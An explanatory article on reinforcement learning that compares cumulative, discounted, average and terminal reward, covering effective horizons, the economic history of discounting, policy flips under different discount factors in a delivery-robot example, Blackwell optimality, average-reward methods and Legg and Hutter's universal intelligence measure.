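# Cumulative and discounted reward as measures of an agent's performance, and where they fail when outcomes come late

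## How a stream of rewards becomes one score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that represents how good that step was. A hundred steps produce a hundred rewards. To compare two agents, we have to combine each agent's rewards into a single score, and there is more than one way to do that.

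An agent can be a person, such as a woman who sells jam at a Friday market. The price of fruit, the weather and the customers make up her environment. Her policy is her rule for what to do in each situation, such as buying fruit on Monday whenever her cash tin holds more than £20. Each step is one day, and the day's reward is the change in the cash in the tin. In an ordinary week she spends £20 on fruit and sugar on Monday, makes jam until Thursday, and takes £30 on Friday, so her rewards from Monday to Friday are −20, 0, 0, 0 and 30.

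This small stream has the features that cause trouble in bigger problems. The reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at most steps. It is also delayed, since the £30 arrives four days after the purchase that earned it. If she had changed the recipe on Tuesday and the labels on Wednesday, she would have to work out which earlier action brought in the money, a problem called credit assignment. To judge on Thursday how the week is going, she needs a surrogate, an early measurement used to predict an outcome that isn't known yet, such as the number of jars on the shelf.

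### Four scores

The plainest score is the undiscounted return, or cumulative reward. The evaluator adds up the rewards over T steps, where T is the horizon:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The jam week scores 10. When chance affects the rewards, as it does at a market, a policy's score is the expected value of this sum, which is its average over many runs.

Adding up rewards works well for an episode, a run with a definite end, such as a game of chess. Continuing tasks, such as heating a building, have no natural end, so the sum can grow without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, note that two infinite totals cannot be compared. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step and an agent that earns 2 at every step both have infinite totals, so the sum cannot be used to rank the second above the first.

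The discounted return gets round this by shrinking later rewards. The evaluator picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The first reward is zero steps away, so it keeps its full weight. It is the only reward that counts when γ = 0, while setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum. At γ = 0.9, Friday's takings in the jam week have a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so the £30 counts as £19.68. The week therefore scores −0.32 even though the seller made a profit, and she would have scored higher by keeping the stall shut.

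Average reward is the reward per step over the long run:

average = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T, as T grows without limit

If every week goes like the first, the average is £2 per working day. This score stays finite and needs no γ. Its weakness is that rewards confined to an early stretch of the run don't affect it. A gift of £1,000 in the first week leaves the long-run average at exactly £2. Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion "underselective" because it can tie policies that earn quite different amounts before they settle into a routine.

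The discounted return multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. For an endless run of jam weeks, where the average reward is 2, the product is −0.08 at γ = 0.9, 1.80 at γ = 0.99 and 1.98 at γ = 0.999.

A terminal score ignores the stream and depends only on how things stand at the end:

score = f(final state)

For the jam seller, the score might be the cash in the tin on Friday night. If she started with £50, she scores 60. Because her daily reward is the change in the tin, the closing balance equals the opening balance plus the undiscounted return, so the two scores rank policies the same way if the horizon and starting balance are the same. The rankings can differ when the reward measures something other than cash. The stopping time also matters. If the score is taken on Thursday night, the tin holds £30 and the unsold jam on the shelf isn't counted.

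These distinctions are still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts decision problems into those that last a fixed number of steps, those that stop when they reach an end state, those that continue forever with discounted rewards, and those whose objective is long-run average reward.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Converting the discount factor γ into a number of steps makes the large difference between 0.99 and 0.999 easier to see.

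The usual conversion is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is the discounted return from a reward of 1 at every step forever. That return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …, and multiplying it by γ removes the first term, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the endless stream is worth the same as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1.

The half-life is the number of steps after which the weight of a reward has fallen to one half. It solves γ^h = 0.5, which gives

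h = ln(0.5) / ln γ

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes the half-life as a readable way to choose a discount factor. The paper discounts past allocations, to set how quickly they lose weight in a measure of fairness, but the same arithmetic works for future rewards. An evaluator who thinks a reward 180 days away should count half as much as one today can solve γ^180 = 0.5 to get a γ of about 0.996 per day.

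| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Weight 10 steps away | Weight 100 steps away | Weight 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.349 | 0.000027 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |

A reward received 1,000 steps from now has about 8,500 times as much weight under γ = 0.999 as under γ = 0.99. Under γ = 0.9 it has practically no weight, since it would need to be more than 10⁴⁵ times as large as an immediate reward to count equally.

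Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, though. A reward that arrives at the horizon has a weight of about 0.37, and more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes rewards as neglected only "far beyond" the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to include all but a small share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For γ = 0.99 and a share of 1 per cent, this is 459 steps rather than 100.

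"Effective horizon" more commonly means 1/(1 − γ), but *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses it for the half-life and calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". In that paper, an agent with γ = 0.95 has a planning range of about 10 to 20 steps, which fits either formula (the half-life is 13.5 steps and the quasi-horizon is 20).

### Why discount at all

Four arguments for discounting recur, and they support rather different things.

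One reason to discount is that it keeps infinite sums finite. If no reward exceeds some maximum, the discounted return cannot exceed that maximum divided by (1 − γ). This is a good reason to use some γ below 1 in a continuing task, but it doesn't favor 0.9 over 0.99999. An episode of a thousand steps doesn't need discounting for this reason, because its plain sum is already finite.

Another reason to discount is that the run may end at any moment. Suppose that at each step there is a chance of 1 − γ that something outside the agent's control stops the run, such as an engine failure or someone unplugging the robot. A reward k steps away arrives only if the run survives k steps, which has probability γ to the power k. The expected plain sum of rewards in such a run therefore equals the discounted return of an endless one. An evaluator can measure this γ. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of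 breaking down for good each day has γ = 0.99 and lasts a hundred days on average.

However, the chance of ending has to be the same everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the model may be inaccurate where the agent's situation or actions affect when the run ends. For example, a robot that avoids stairs lasts longer than one that doesn't. Making up a survival rate doesn't help either. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* accepts geometric discounting for an agent with a fixed chance of survival per step, but objects that this only introduces a new arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ).

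Another reason to discount is a preference for having things sooner. When the rewards are money, this preference is easy to defend, and γ can be calculated from the interest rate. At 5 per cent a year, £1 next year is worth about 95p now, so γ is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Points in a game or days of good health have no interest rate from which to calculate γ. People's preferences don't settle its value either. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* cites measurements in humans and animals that often fit a hyperbolic curve, which flattens out at long delays, better than a constant γ. A person who discounts this way may drop a plan as its date approaches.

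The last argument for discounting is about learning. The return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the following step. Many algorithms use this relation to learn the value of every situation. They start with a guess for each one, replace it with the reward plus γ times the guess for the next situation, and repeat. When the calculation is exact, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less (a contraction), so the guesses converge to the right values from any starting point. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut the largest error to a hundredth of its size. Guaranteeing the same reduction takes 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 there is no such guarantee.

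Discounting also makes estimates learned from experience less noisy, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, which depend on every chance event along the way. But it biases the estimates, since those distant rewards may matter. Dewanto and Gallagher describe how the variance of the estimates rises and their bias falls as 1/(1 − γ) increases. In their example, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation, learned more slowly with higher discount factors and arrived at worse policies with lower ones.

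This last argument concerns the learner's convenience and has no bearing on which outcomes are good. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore separate a discount factor that is part of the problem, such as a real interest rate or a real risk of breakdown, from an "artificial" one that is part of the solution method. This seems the most useful distinction in the area. An engineer can train an agent with an artificial γ and then score it by the plain sum, provided nobody confuses the discounted total with the plain one.

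### Where the formula came from

Economists debated discounting long before it was used to train machines. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones, and called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and a product of "the weakness of the imagination".

His imaginary nation lives forever, so he had to deal with infinite sums. He took the highest rate of enjoyment that the nation could ever attain or approach, which he named Bliss, and added up how far each moment falls short of it. With enough saving, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest. So an infinite future does not by itself make discounting necessary.

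Later in the same paper, Ramsey worked out the discounted case anyway. He used the example of a rate at which an enjoyment a hundred years off counts half as much as one today, which gives a yearly γ of about 0.993 and an effective horizon of about 145 years. He insisted on a constant rate because he had assumed that all generations share the same system of preferences. If the rate varied, people in 1928 would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 differently from people alive in 2000.

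Ramsey's own view is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he seems to have cared rather less about the far future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper dealt with the right rate for a whole society. If that is right, Ramsey could hold two discount factors without contradiction, because one applied to himself and the other to society.

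The formula took its modern shape in a 1937 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. In the notation of Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, with the sum written out, a person's utility over time is

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + ρ) + u(c₂)/(1 + ρ)² + …

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c in one period and ρ is the discount rate. Write γ for 1/(1 + ρ) and put rewards in place of satisfactions, and this is the discounted return.

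*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted to measure utility on a scale where differences are meaningful. He imagined giving a person a sum of money to spread over a period, and inferring the utility function from the pattern of spending. To do this, he had to assume that the person maximises a discounted sum, an assumption he called "completely arbitrary". He also rejected the result as a measure of how well off anyone is, writing that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

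Few took notice, and according to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted the model almost at once to describe behaviour and to judge public policy, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest.

Discounting's standing rose again with Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), which examined how a person ranks endless programmes of consumption. Koopmans assumed that utility changes continuously with consumption, that consumption in a given period makes some difference, and that there is a best programme and a worst. He also assumed that consumption in one period does not alter the ranking of what happens in others, and that the ranking of two programmes stays the same if both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same consumption. These assumptions imply that, for broad classes of programmes, the person must be impatient, preferring the better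 outcome first.

This proves that agents discount if they satisfy the postulates, not that all rational agents do. Frederick and colleagues stress that Koopmans never argued that the model was psychologically or ethically plausible. The postulate about separate periods is the easiest to doubt, because it implies that whether someone wants Thai or Italian food tonight doesn't depend on what they ate last night.

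Scores that add up rewards do not measure how steady the rewards are, either. The plain sum is 20 both for an agent that earns 5, 5, 5, 5 and for one that earns 0, 10, 0, 10. An evaluator who values steadiness has to build it into the rewards.

Samuelson's disclaimer also applies to agents. A formula ranks policies, but the algebra cannot settle whether anyone should want that ranking. To judge a score, we can ask what it ranks highest and whether the evaluator wanted that. At γ = 0.9, the jam seller's highest-scoring week is the one in which she makes no jam. That may be right if her rent is due on Wednesday, but it is wrong if she hopes to live off the stall. The cash in the tin is itself a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for her goal. If her goal is a loyal set of customers, she could water down the jam and raise all four scores for a few Fridays. That would be reward hacking, which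 means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

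## A robot choosing between two delivery rounds

A delivery robot in an office can make either of two rounds. The printer round takes 5 steps and gives a reward of 5 on the last one. The mail round takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 20 on the last one. All other steps give no reward. Both rounds end at the robot's home station, where it chooses again, and the work goes on forever.

Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, uses this problem to show how a discount factor can pick out the wrong policy. (The paper prints the mail reward as 10, but its results need 20. With 10, the two rounds would have the same average.)

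The printer round averages a reward of 1 per step and the mail round averages 2. Over 1,000 steps, a robot that only delivers mail earns 2,000 and a robot that only visits the printer earns 1,000. The plain sum is higher for mail at every horizon of 10 steps or more.

If the robot had only 15 steps left, it would do best to make one mail round and then one printer round, for a total of 25, because it couldn't finish a second mail round. Kaelbling (1996) notes that an agent with a known lifetime may change its policy as the end approaches. This robot has no deadline, so its best policy under a plain average is to deliver mail forever.

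### Where the ranking flips

Now score the same two policies by discounted return, starting from the home station. The first printer payment is four steps away from the first step, so its weight is γ⁴, and another payment follows every 5 steps:

printer = 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹ + 5γ¹⁴ + … = 5γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁵)

The first mail payment has a weight of γ⁹, and another follows every 10 steps:

mail = 20γ⁹ + 20γ¹⁹ + 20γ²⁹ + … = 20γ⁹ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

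Since 1 − γ¹⁰ equals (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the mail value divided by the printer value is 4γ⁵/(1 + γ⁵). This ratio is above 1 when 3γ⁵ > 1, so the mail round has the higher value when γ is greater than 3^(−1/5), or about 0.803.

The 3 comes from comparing the two rounds over ten steps. The robot can collect 5 from the printer on the fifth step and another 5 on the tenth, or 20 from the mail on the tenth. Both rounds give at least 5 on the tenth step, so that part cancels. This leaves a choice between 5 on the fifth step and 15 on the tenth, and the 15 is worth more if five steps of discounting leave it with more than a third of its value.

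At γ = 0.7, the printer policy scores 1.44 and the mail policy 0.83. At γ = 0.9, the printer policy scores 8.01 and the mail policy 11.90. A robot trained perfectly at γ = 0.7 would therefore visit the printer forever and earn half the reward it could. The learning algorithm would have worked correctly, because the printer policy does maximise the score it was given. At the γ where the two policies score equally, the effective horizon is only about 5 steps, half the length of a mail round.

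### More rounds, more switches

Suppose the office adds an archive round, which takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 60 at the end, an average of 3 per step. By the same reasoning, choosing between the mail and archive rounds is equivalent to choosing between a reward of 20 now and 40 ten steps later. The archive round has the higher discounted reward when γ¹⁰ is above one half, which requires γ to be above about 0.933.

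| γ | Printer round | Mail round | Archive round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 | 9.23 |
| 0.95 | 18.00 | 31.41 | 35.29 |
| 0.99 | 98.00 | 191.08 | 272.22 |

Discount factors now fall into three intervals, each with a different best policy. If an engineer had chosen γ = 0.9 because it worked for the first two rounds, the robot would never choose the most profitable round.

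Every problem with finitely many states (situations the agent can be in) and actions behaves like this. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, builds on a theorem by Smallwood. The theorem shows that the values of γ from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is best throughout. The best policies in neighbouring intervals differ in a single state. At the boundary between the intervals, the two policies are worth the same from every state.

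Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues use the theorem in reverse to infer an agent's discount factor from its behaviour. If the robot with three rounds always delivers mail, and we know it maximises discounted reward, its γ must lie between 0.803 and 0.933.

The last interval of discount factors, which runs up to 1, matters most. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best from every state for all discount factors from some critical value up to 1. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every finite problem has such a policy. In the office with two rounds, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to deliver mail, and the critical value is 0.803. Adding the archive round raises the critical value to 0.933.

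A Blackwell-optimal policy also earns the highest possible average reward. This suggests keeping the convenience of discounting and choosing a γ above the critical value, but that value is hard to determine.

### Why a safe discount factor is hard to choose

A general upper limit on the critical value does exist. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues quote one from Gurvich and Miltersen:

1 − 1 / ((n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²))

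Here n is the number of states and M is a bound on the size of the numbers that describe the problem. The office with two rounds has 14 states, counting each stop on the way, and its largest reward is 20. For this problem the formula gives a decimal that begins with more than 500 nines, which is a correct limit but too close to 1 for an engineer to use. The true critical value is 0.803.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why a better general answer is not available. Imagine an agent that can collect a small reward r at every step by staying where it is. At a place H steps away it could collect a much larger reward R at every step, but it would earn nothing on the way. Staying is worth r/(1 − γ), and walking is worth γ^H · R/(1 − γ). The agent should walk only if γ^H is greater than r/R, so the critical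 value is

γ* = (r/R)^(1/H)

If the small reward is 1 per cent of the large one, the critical value of γ is 0.631 at a distance of 10 steps, 0.955 at 100 steps and 0.9954 at 1,000 steps. An engineer who knows both rewards and the distance can calculate this value. Denis proves that knowing only two of the three isn't enough, because whatever γ the engineer picks, some problem fits the two known numbers but needs a higher γ. For example, if both rewards are known, the large one may be further away than the engineer assumed.

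Raising γ gradually until the behaviour stops changing doesn't solve this. Denis's agent stays put at every γ below the critical value, so its behaviour gives no sign that a higher γ would change it. *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards* helps somewhat by bounding the average reward of a policy trained with discounting. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time, roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process. But an engineer with a new problem seldom knows the mixing time either.

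Even a γ above the critical value may fail in practice. Denis calculated the critical value for a small problem of this kind, about 0.847, and ran a learning algorithm with γ less than a ten-billionth above it. In all five runs the agent learned to stay with the small reward, after an average of about 26 billion steps. The value of this policy differed from that of the best policy by only about 0.0005, well within the algorithm's error tolerance of 0.05. With γ raised to 0.85, all five runs found the best policy. Five runs on one tiny problem are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the cause is general. Near a critical value, two policies have almost the same discounted value, however much their long-run earnings differ.

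Dewanto and Gallagher point out that γ can also be too close to 1. Because computers calculate with limited precision, they may then fail to distinguish policies that have equal average rewards but earn different amounts early on.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that raising γ can fail to close the gap between discounted and plain totals when the agent can go round in a cycle. In their example, an agent pays 1 to move from a first state to a second. There it can pay another 1 to finish, or it can collect a reward c and return to the first state. (It can also waste steps in the first state at a cost of 1 each, which never helps.)

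If c is below 1, every trip round the cycle loses money. The plain total of cycling forever is minus infinity, and finishing costs only 2. Under discounting, comparing the two choices at the second state shows that cycling wins whenever

γ² + γ < 1 + c

Yin and colleagues set c equal to γ. The condition then becomes γ² < 1, which is true for every discount factor below 1, so the policy with the best discounted return always has the worst plain total.

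This result depends on changing the reward along with the discount factor. If c stays fixed at 0.9, the agent cycles only up to a γ of about 0.966 and finishes above that. If c is 0.99, the switch comes at about 0.997. For any fixed c below 1, the agent will finish if γ is raised far enough, as Blackwell's theorem requires. The example shows that no single γ makes the agent finish for every c below 1, which is close to what Denis found.

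Yin and colleagues also derive a limit on how much plain reward a discounted learner can lose. One term is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible run, which is infinite in a problem with cycles. The limit then guarantees nothing, although the loss may still be small. To fix this, they change the rewards instead of γ. In the example, crediting the agent with 2/γ for reaching the end makes finishing the best policy under both plain and discounted reward.

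### When the agent can't represent every policy

So far the robot could follow any policy. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting has a more fundamental fault in continuing tasks when the available policies are restricted.

A policy is usually called optimal if its discounted return is at least as high as any other policy's from every state. In a small problem, the agent can store a separate action for each state in a table, and at least one such table always gives an optimal policy. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, a compact rule such as a neural network that can't represent every possible policy. The optimal policy may be one it can't represent, and the policies that remain may each be better from some states and worse from others.

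Suppose the robot works in two corridors, A and B, that look identical to its camera. It must therefore turn left in both or right in both. Turning left pays 3 in corridor A and nothing in B. Turning right pays nothing in A and 2 in B. Either way, the robot then moves to the other corridor. At γ = 0.5 the two available policies have these values:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward |
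|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

Left is better from A and right is better from B, so neither policy is optimal by the usual definition. Comparing policies this way gives only a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. A robot that could tell the corridors apart would turn left in A and right in B, and would beat both policies from either starting point. Average reward gives each policy a single number and ranks left above right.

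In this example, any γ above two-thirds also makes left better from both corridors. This helps only an engineer who knows to set γ that high, so the problem of the unknown critical value remains.

A natural repair is to average a policy's values over all states, to get one number. Naik and colleagues show that if the weights are the shares of time that the policy spends in each state, discounting drops out of the ranking altogether. Write d(s) for the long-run share of time spent in state s, r(s) for the expected reward there, and v(s) for the discounted return from there. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′:

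v(s) = r(s) + γ · E[v(s′)]

Now average both sides over all states, using the weights d(s), and let J be the weighted average of v. The rewards average out to the average reward per step, r̄. The last term averages out to γJ, because a robot whose position follows the long-run shares will still follow them one step later. This gives

J = r̄ + γJ, so J = r̄ / (1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever γ is. In the corridor example, the discounted values 4 and 2 average 3, and multiplying by 1 − 0.5 gives the average reward, 1.5.

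The same identity explains the robot's odd behaviour at γ = 0.7. Averaged over all the stops on its round, the printer policy has a value of 3.33 and the mail policy 6.67. But the robot chooses at the home station, where each payment is furthest away and the values are 1.44 for the printer policy and 0.83 for the mail policy. Q-learning and similar algorithms pick the action with the highest discounted value in the current state, without accounting for how that choice changes the states the robot will spend its time in. So γ affects what these algorithms learn, even though it doesn't affect the ranking by J.

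An evaluator could also give every policy a single number by averaging its state values, weighted by how often runs start in each state. If the robot always starts in corridor B, then at γ = 0.5 the right-turning policy has the higher value, 2.67 compared with 2.

Naik and colleagues reject this reply. They argue that weighting by starting states gives "undue importance" to the early part of a life that never ends, since the agent may never return to those states. In the corridors, one good first step would decide the ranking, and the robot would then earn 1 per step forever instead of 1.5. They accept that other weights could be useful in certain applications, but the designer would have to supply them as an extra part of the problem.

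This answer is persuasive for a robot that runs for years with an artificial γ, but it doesn't quite support the title of their paper. Maximising the discounted return from a given start is an optimisation problem with a definite answer among the available policies. The objection is that it is often the wrong problem. Where γ reflects a real interest rate, today is special for the person paying, so it is reasonable to give it extra weight.

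### Learning the average directly

Naik and colleagues recommend maximising average reward instead. The early evidence was mixed. Mahadevan, in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested an average-reward method called R-learning on a grid world and a simulated robot. With careful tuning, it could beat Q-learning on both, but it was sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck in suboptimal cycles.

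Part of the advantage may come from how algorithms store values. Schneckenreither explains that a discounted value is the sum of three parts: the average reward divided by (1 − γ), a "bias" equal to the extra reward a policy earns by starting from a particular state, and an error term that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In one of his examples, the average reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, so the first part is 100 in every state. The better of two actions has a value of 100.502 and the other 100.482. The learner has to detect this difference of 0.02 on top of a constant that is irrelevant to the choice of action.

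In *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, Naik (2024) removes the constant by estimating the average reward and subtracting it from each reward before learning, a modest change to a standard discounted algorithm. In his experiments, which included a queueing problem and a swinging pendulum, the change improved learning, and performance did not deteriorate as γ approached 1. This result weakens the case for abandoning discounting as a method, since much of the trouble near γ = 1 disappears. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* also weakens that case. It shows that discounted estimates approach the average-reward ones as γ approaches 1, and argues that with suitable scaling the two methods also behave similarly during learning.

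Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *EVAL*, extended average-reward learning to neural networks with an entropy term, which penalises the agent for departing from a default policy and so keeps its behaviour varied. On standard control tasks, their method compared well with other algorithms in stability and speed. They also ran a discounted learner in a grid world at many values of γ and found the usual trade-off, in which some low values gave low rewards and high values needed more computation. The average-reward method matched the discounted results at high γ without requiring a choice of γ. It can also estimate the mixing time, and from that a γ above which further increases bring little benefit. But an engineer has to solve the problem to get this estimate, so it cannot guide the first attempt.

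### What the average leaves out

The first objection to average reward is that early losses have no effect on the long-run average, just as the jam seller's early gain of £1,000 had none. Suppose the robot knocks a server worth 10,000 down the stairs on its first step and then delivers mail perfectly. Its average reward is about −8 after 1,000 steps and 1.99 after a million. In the limit it is exactly 2, the same as for a robot that broke nothing. A discounted return would subtract the full 10,000, because the loss comes on the first step.

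The problem is most extreme in tasks that end. A common model of these tasks keeps the agent in a final state forever, earning no reward. Dewanto and Gallagher observe that every policy then has an average reward of 0, so a win at chess scores the same as a loss.

Breaking ties by bias helps. The bias adds up the differences between each reward and the long-run average, so the robot that broke the server comes out 10,000 behind. Schneckenreither's algorithm compares averages first and uses early rewards only when the averages are equal. But with this order, no finite loss can outweigh a higher average, however slight. A robot that breaks the server and then earns 2.0001 per step ranks above a careful one that earns 2, even though the robot that broke the server would need 100 million steps to make up the loss, or about 190 years at one step a minute.

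Average reward does reflect a permanent loss that lowers future reward, and gives it more weight than discounting would. Naik's thesis gives the example of a Mars rover that damages one of its sensors on a rock and has to use the damaged sensor on every later trip. If the damage lowers the rover's reward per step, its average reward is permanently lower.

However, theories of average-reward learning often assume that such damage is never permanent. Naik makes the common assumption that an agent can always get back to any state from any other, so the best average reward is the same wherever it starts. His rover breaks this assumption because it can't return to having a working sensor. Dewanto and Gallagher consider it an advantage of discounting that its theory needs no such assumption. Adamczyk and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that under any fixed policy the agent can eventually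 reach every state from every other. In a problem that meets their condition, a rover that breaks its sensor will eventually have a working one again, whichever fixed policy it follows.

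## Scoring intelligence across all environments

The delivery robot worked in a single office. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, add up the reward an agent would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, and propose this total as a definition of intelligence. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turn it into a formula:

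Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ (mu) is an environment, including its rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected undiscounted return in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer. E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The score Υ (upsilon) is a weighted sum of returns.

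The set E is infinite, so the environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program it needs. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits has about one millionth. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a polynomial can fit those four numbers and continue with 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to make guesses like this all the time. If simple environments weigh more, agents that try simple explanations first will score higher on average.

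An environment can be complex but easy, for example if it has intricate rules but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because it earns little reward in any environment except chess. No program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave a practical test to later work.

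### Where the discounting went

Legg and Hutter compare two agents before introducing the limit of 1 on total reward. A steady agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. An exploring agent averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps, the steady agent has about 90 and the exploring agent has 36. The exploring agent catches up at step 640 and stays ahead after that. Under discounting, the exploring agent has the higher return over an endless run only if γ is above about 0.9983.

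Picking a γ would settle the comparison. With γ = 0.95, for example, a reward of 0.7 that is 100 steps away is worth only about 0.004. But Legg and Hutter point out that whatever horizon is chosen, some task needs a longer one, a problem Denis later studied. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They conclude that geometric discounting has "simply expressed this weighting as a parameter", and they want one definition of intelligence, not a different one for each γ.

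Legg and Hutter next consider giving the reward at step i a weight of 1/i², with i counted from the start of the agent's life. The weight remaining after step k is roughly 1/k, and about half of that falls between steps k and 2k. An agent that is 10 steps old therefore looks about 10 steps ahead, and one that is 1,000 steps old looks about 1,000 ahead. They find this appealing because people of a given age seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. Nobody has to choose a time scale. However, the first ten steps carry 94 per cent of the total weight, which penalizes an agent that starts out knowing nothing.

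In the end, Legg and Hutter drop discounting and require that the total reward from any environment be at most 1, so the undiscounted sum is always finite.

The delivery robot's office is not in E, because it gives out reward forever without shrinking it. To be in E, its rewards would have to shrink over time. In one version they might be multiplied by 0.7 at each step, and in another by 0.9. The printer round is best in the 0.7 version and the mail round in the 0.9 version. E contains both versions, along with every other reward schedule that a program can produce.

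Under this approach, the agent needs no discount factor of its own, because it can learn from each office's payments which round is worth more. But the evaluator still has to decide how much early and late rewards count. That decision is now hard to see because it is part of the complexity weights, which depend on the choice of reference computer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call the approach elegant, but point out that an explicit discount lets whoever controls the agent adjust how short-sighted it is.

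Critics also objected that the real world has no limit on total reward. Legg and Hutter replied that rewards are an interpretation of the world, so a separate goal system could impose the limit. They suggest geometric discounting as one simple way to do that.

### Waiting forever

A limit on total reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will ever collect any. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives an example in which an agent can wait or act at each step. Waiting earns no reward. The first time the agent acts, at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, and nothing after that. The reward is 0.5 for acting at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100.

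An agent that maximises the plain sum of rewards and knows it has 100 steps should act on the last one. If it has a million steps, it should wait for the millionth. With no deadline, acting one step later is always better, so there is no best policy. An agent that follows this reasoning waits forever and earns nothing, which is the worst policy of all, although it could have got as close to 1 as it liked. The example meets Legg and Hutter's condition because no agent can collect more than 1.

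Geometric discounting ends the wait. Moving the action from step k to step k + 1 multiplies the reward by k²/(k² − 1) and the discount weight by γ. The delay is worthwhile only if

γ > 1 − 1/k²

With γ = 0.999, this is true up to step 31, so the agent acts at step 32 and collects about 0.97. A γ closer to 1 makes the agent wait longer for a slightly larger reward.

### Plans that the agent never carries out

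Lattimore and Hutter describe another agent that never collects, for a different reason. It counts the rewards from the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later rewards. The reward for acting is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, and again the agent can collect only once.

At the first step, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait one step and then act. At the second step, its window has moved, so it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and makes the same decision. It never collects a reward because at every step it plans to do so at the next one.

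The undiscounted agent with no deadline never planned to act, so it didn't break any plan, but the agent with the moving window changes its plan at every step. Lattimore and Hutter call a discount scheme time consistent if, in every environment, a plan that is best by the weights the agent uses now is still best by the weights it uses later.

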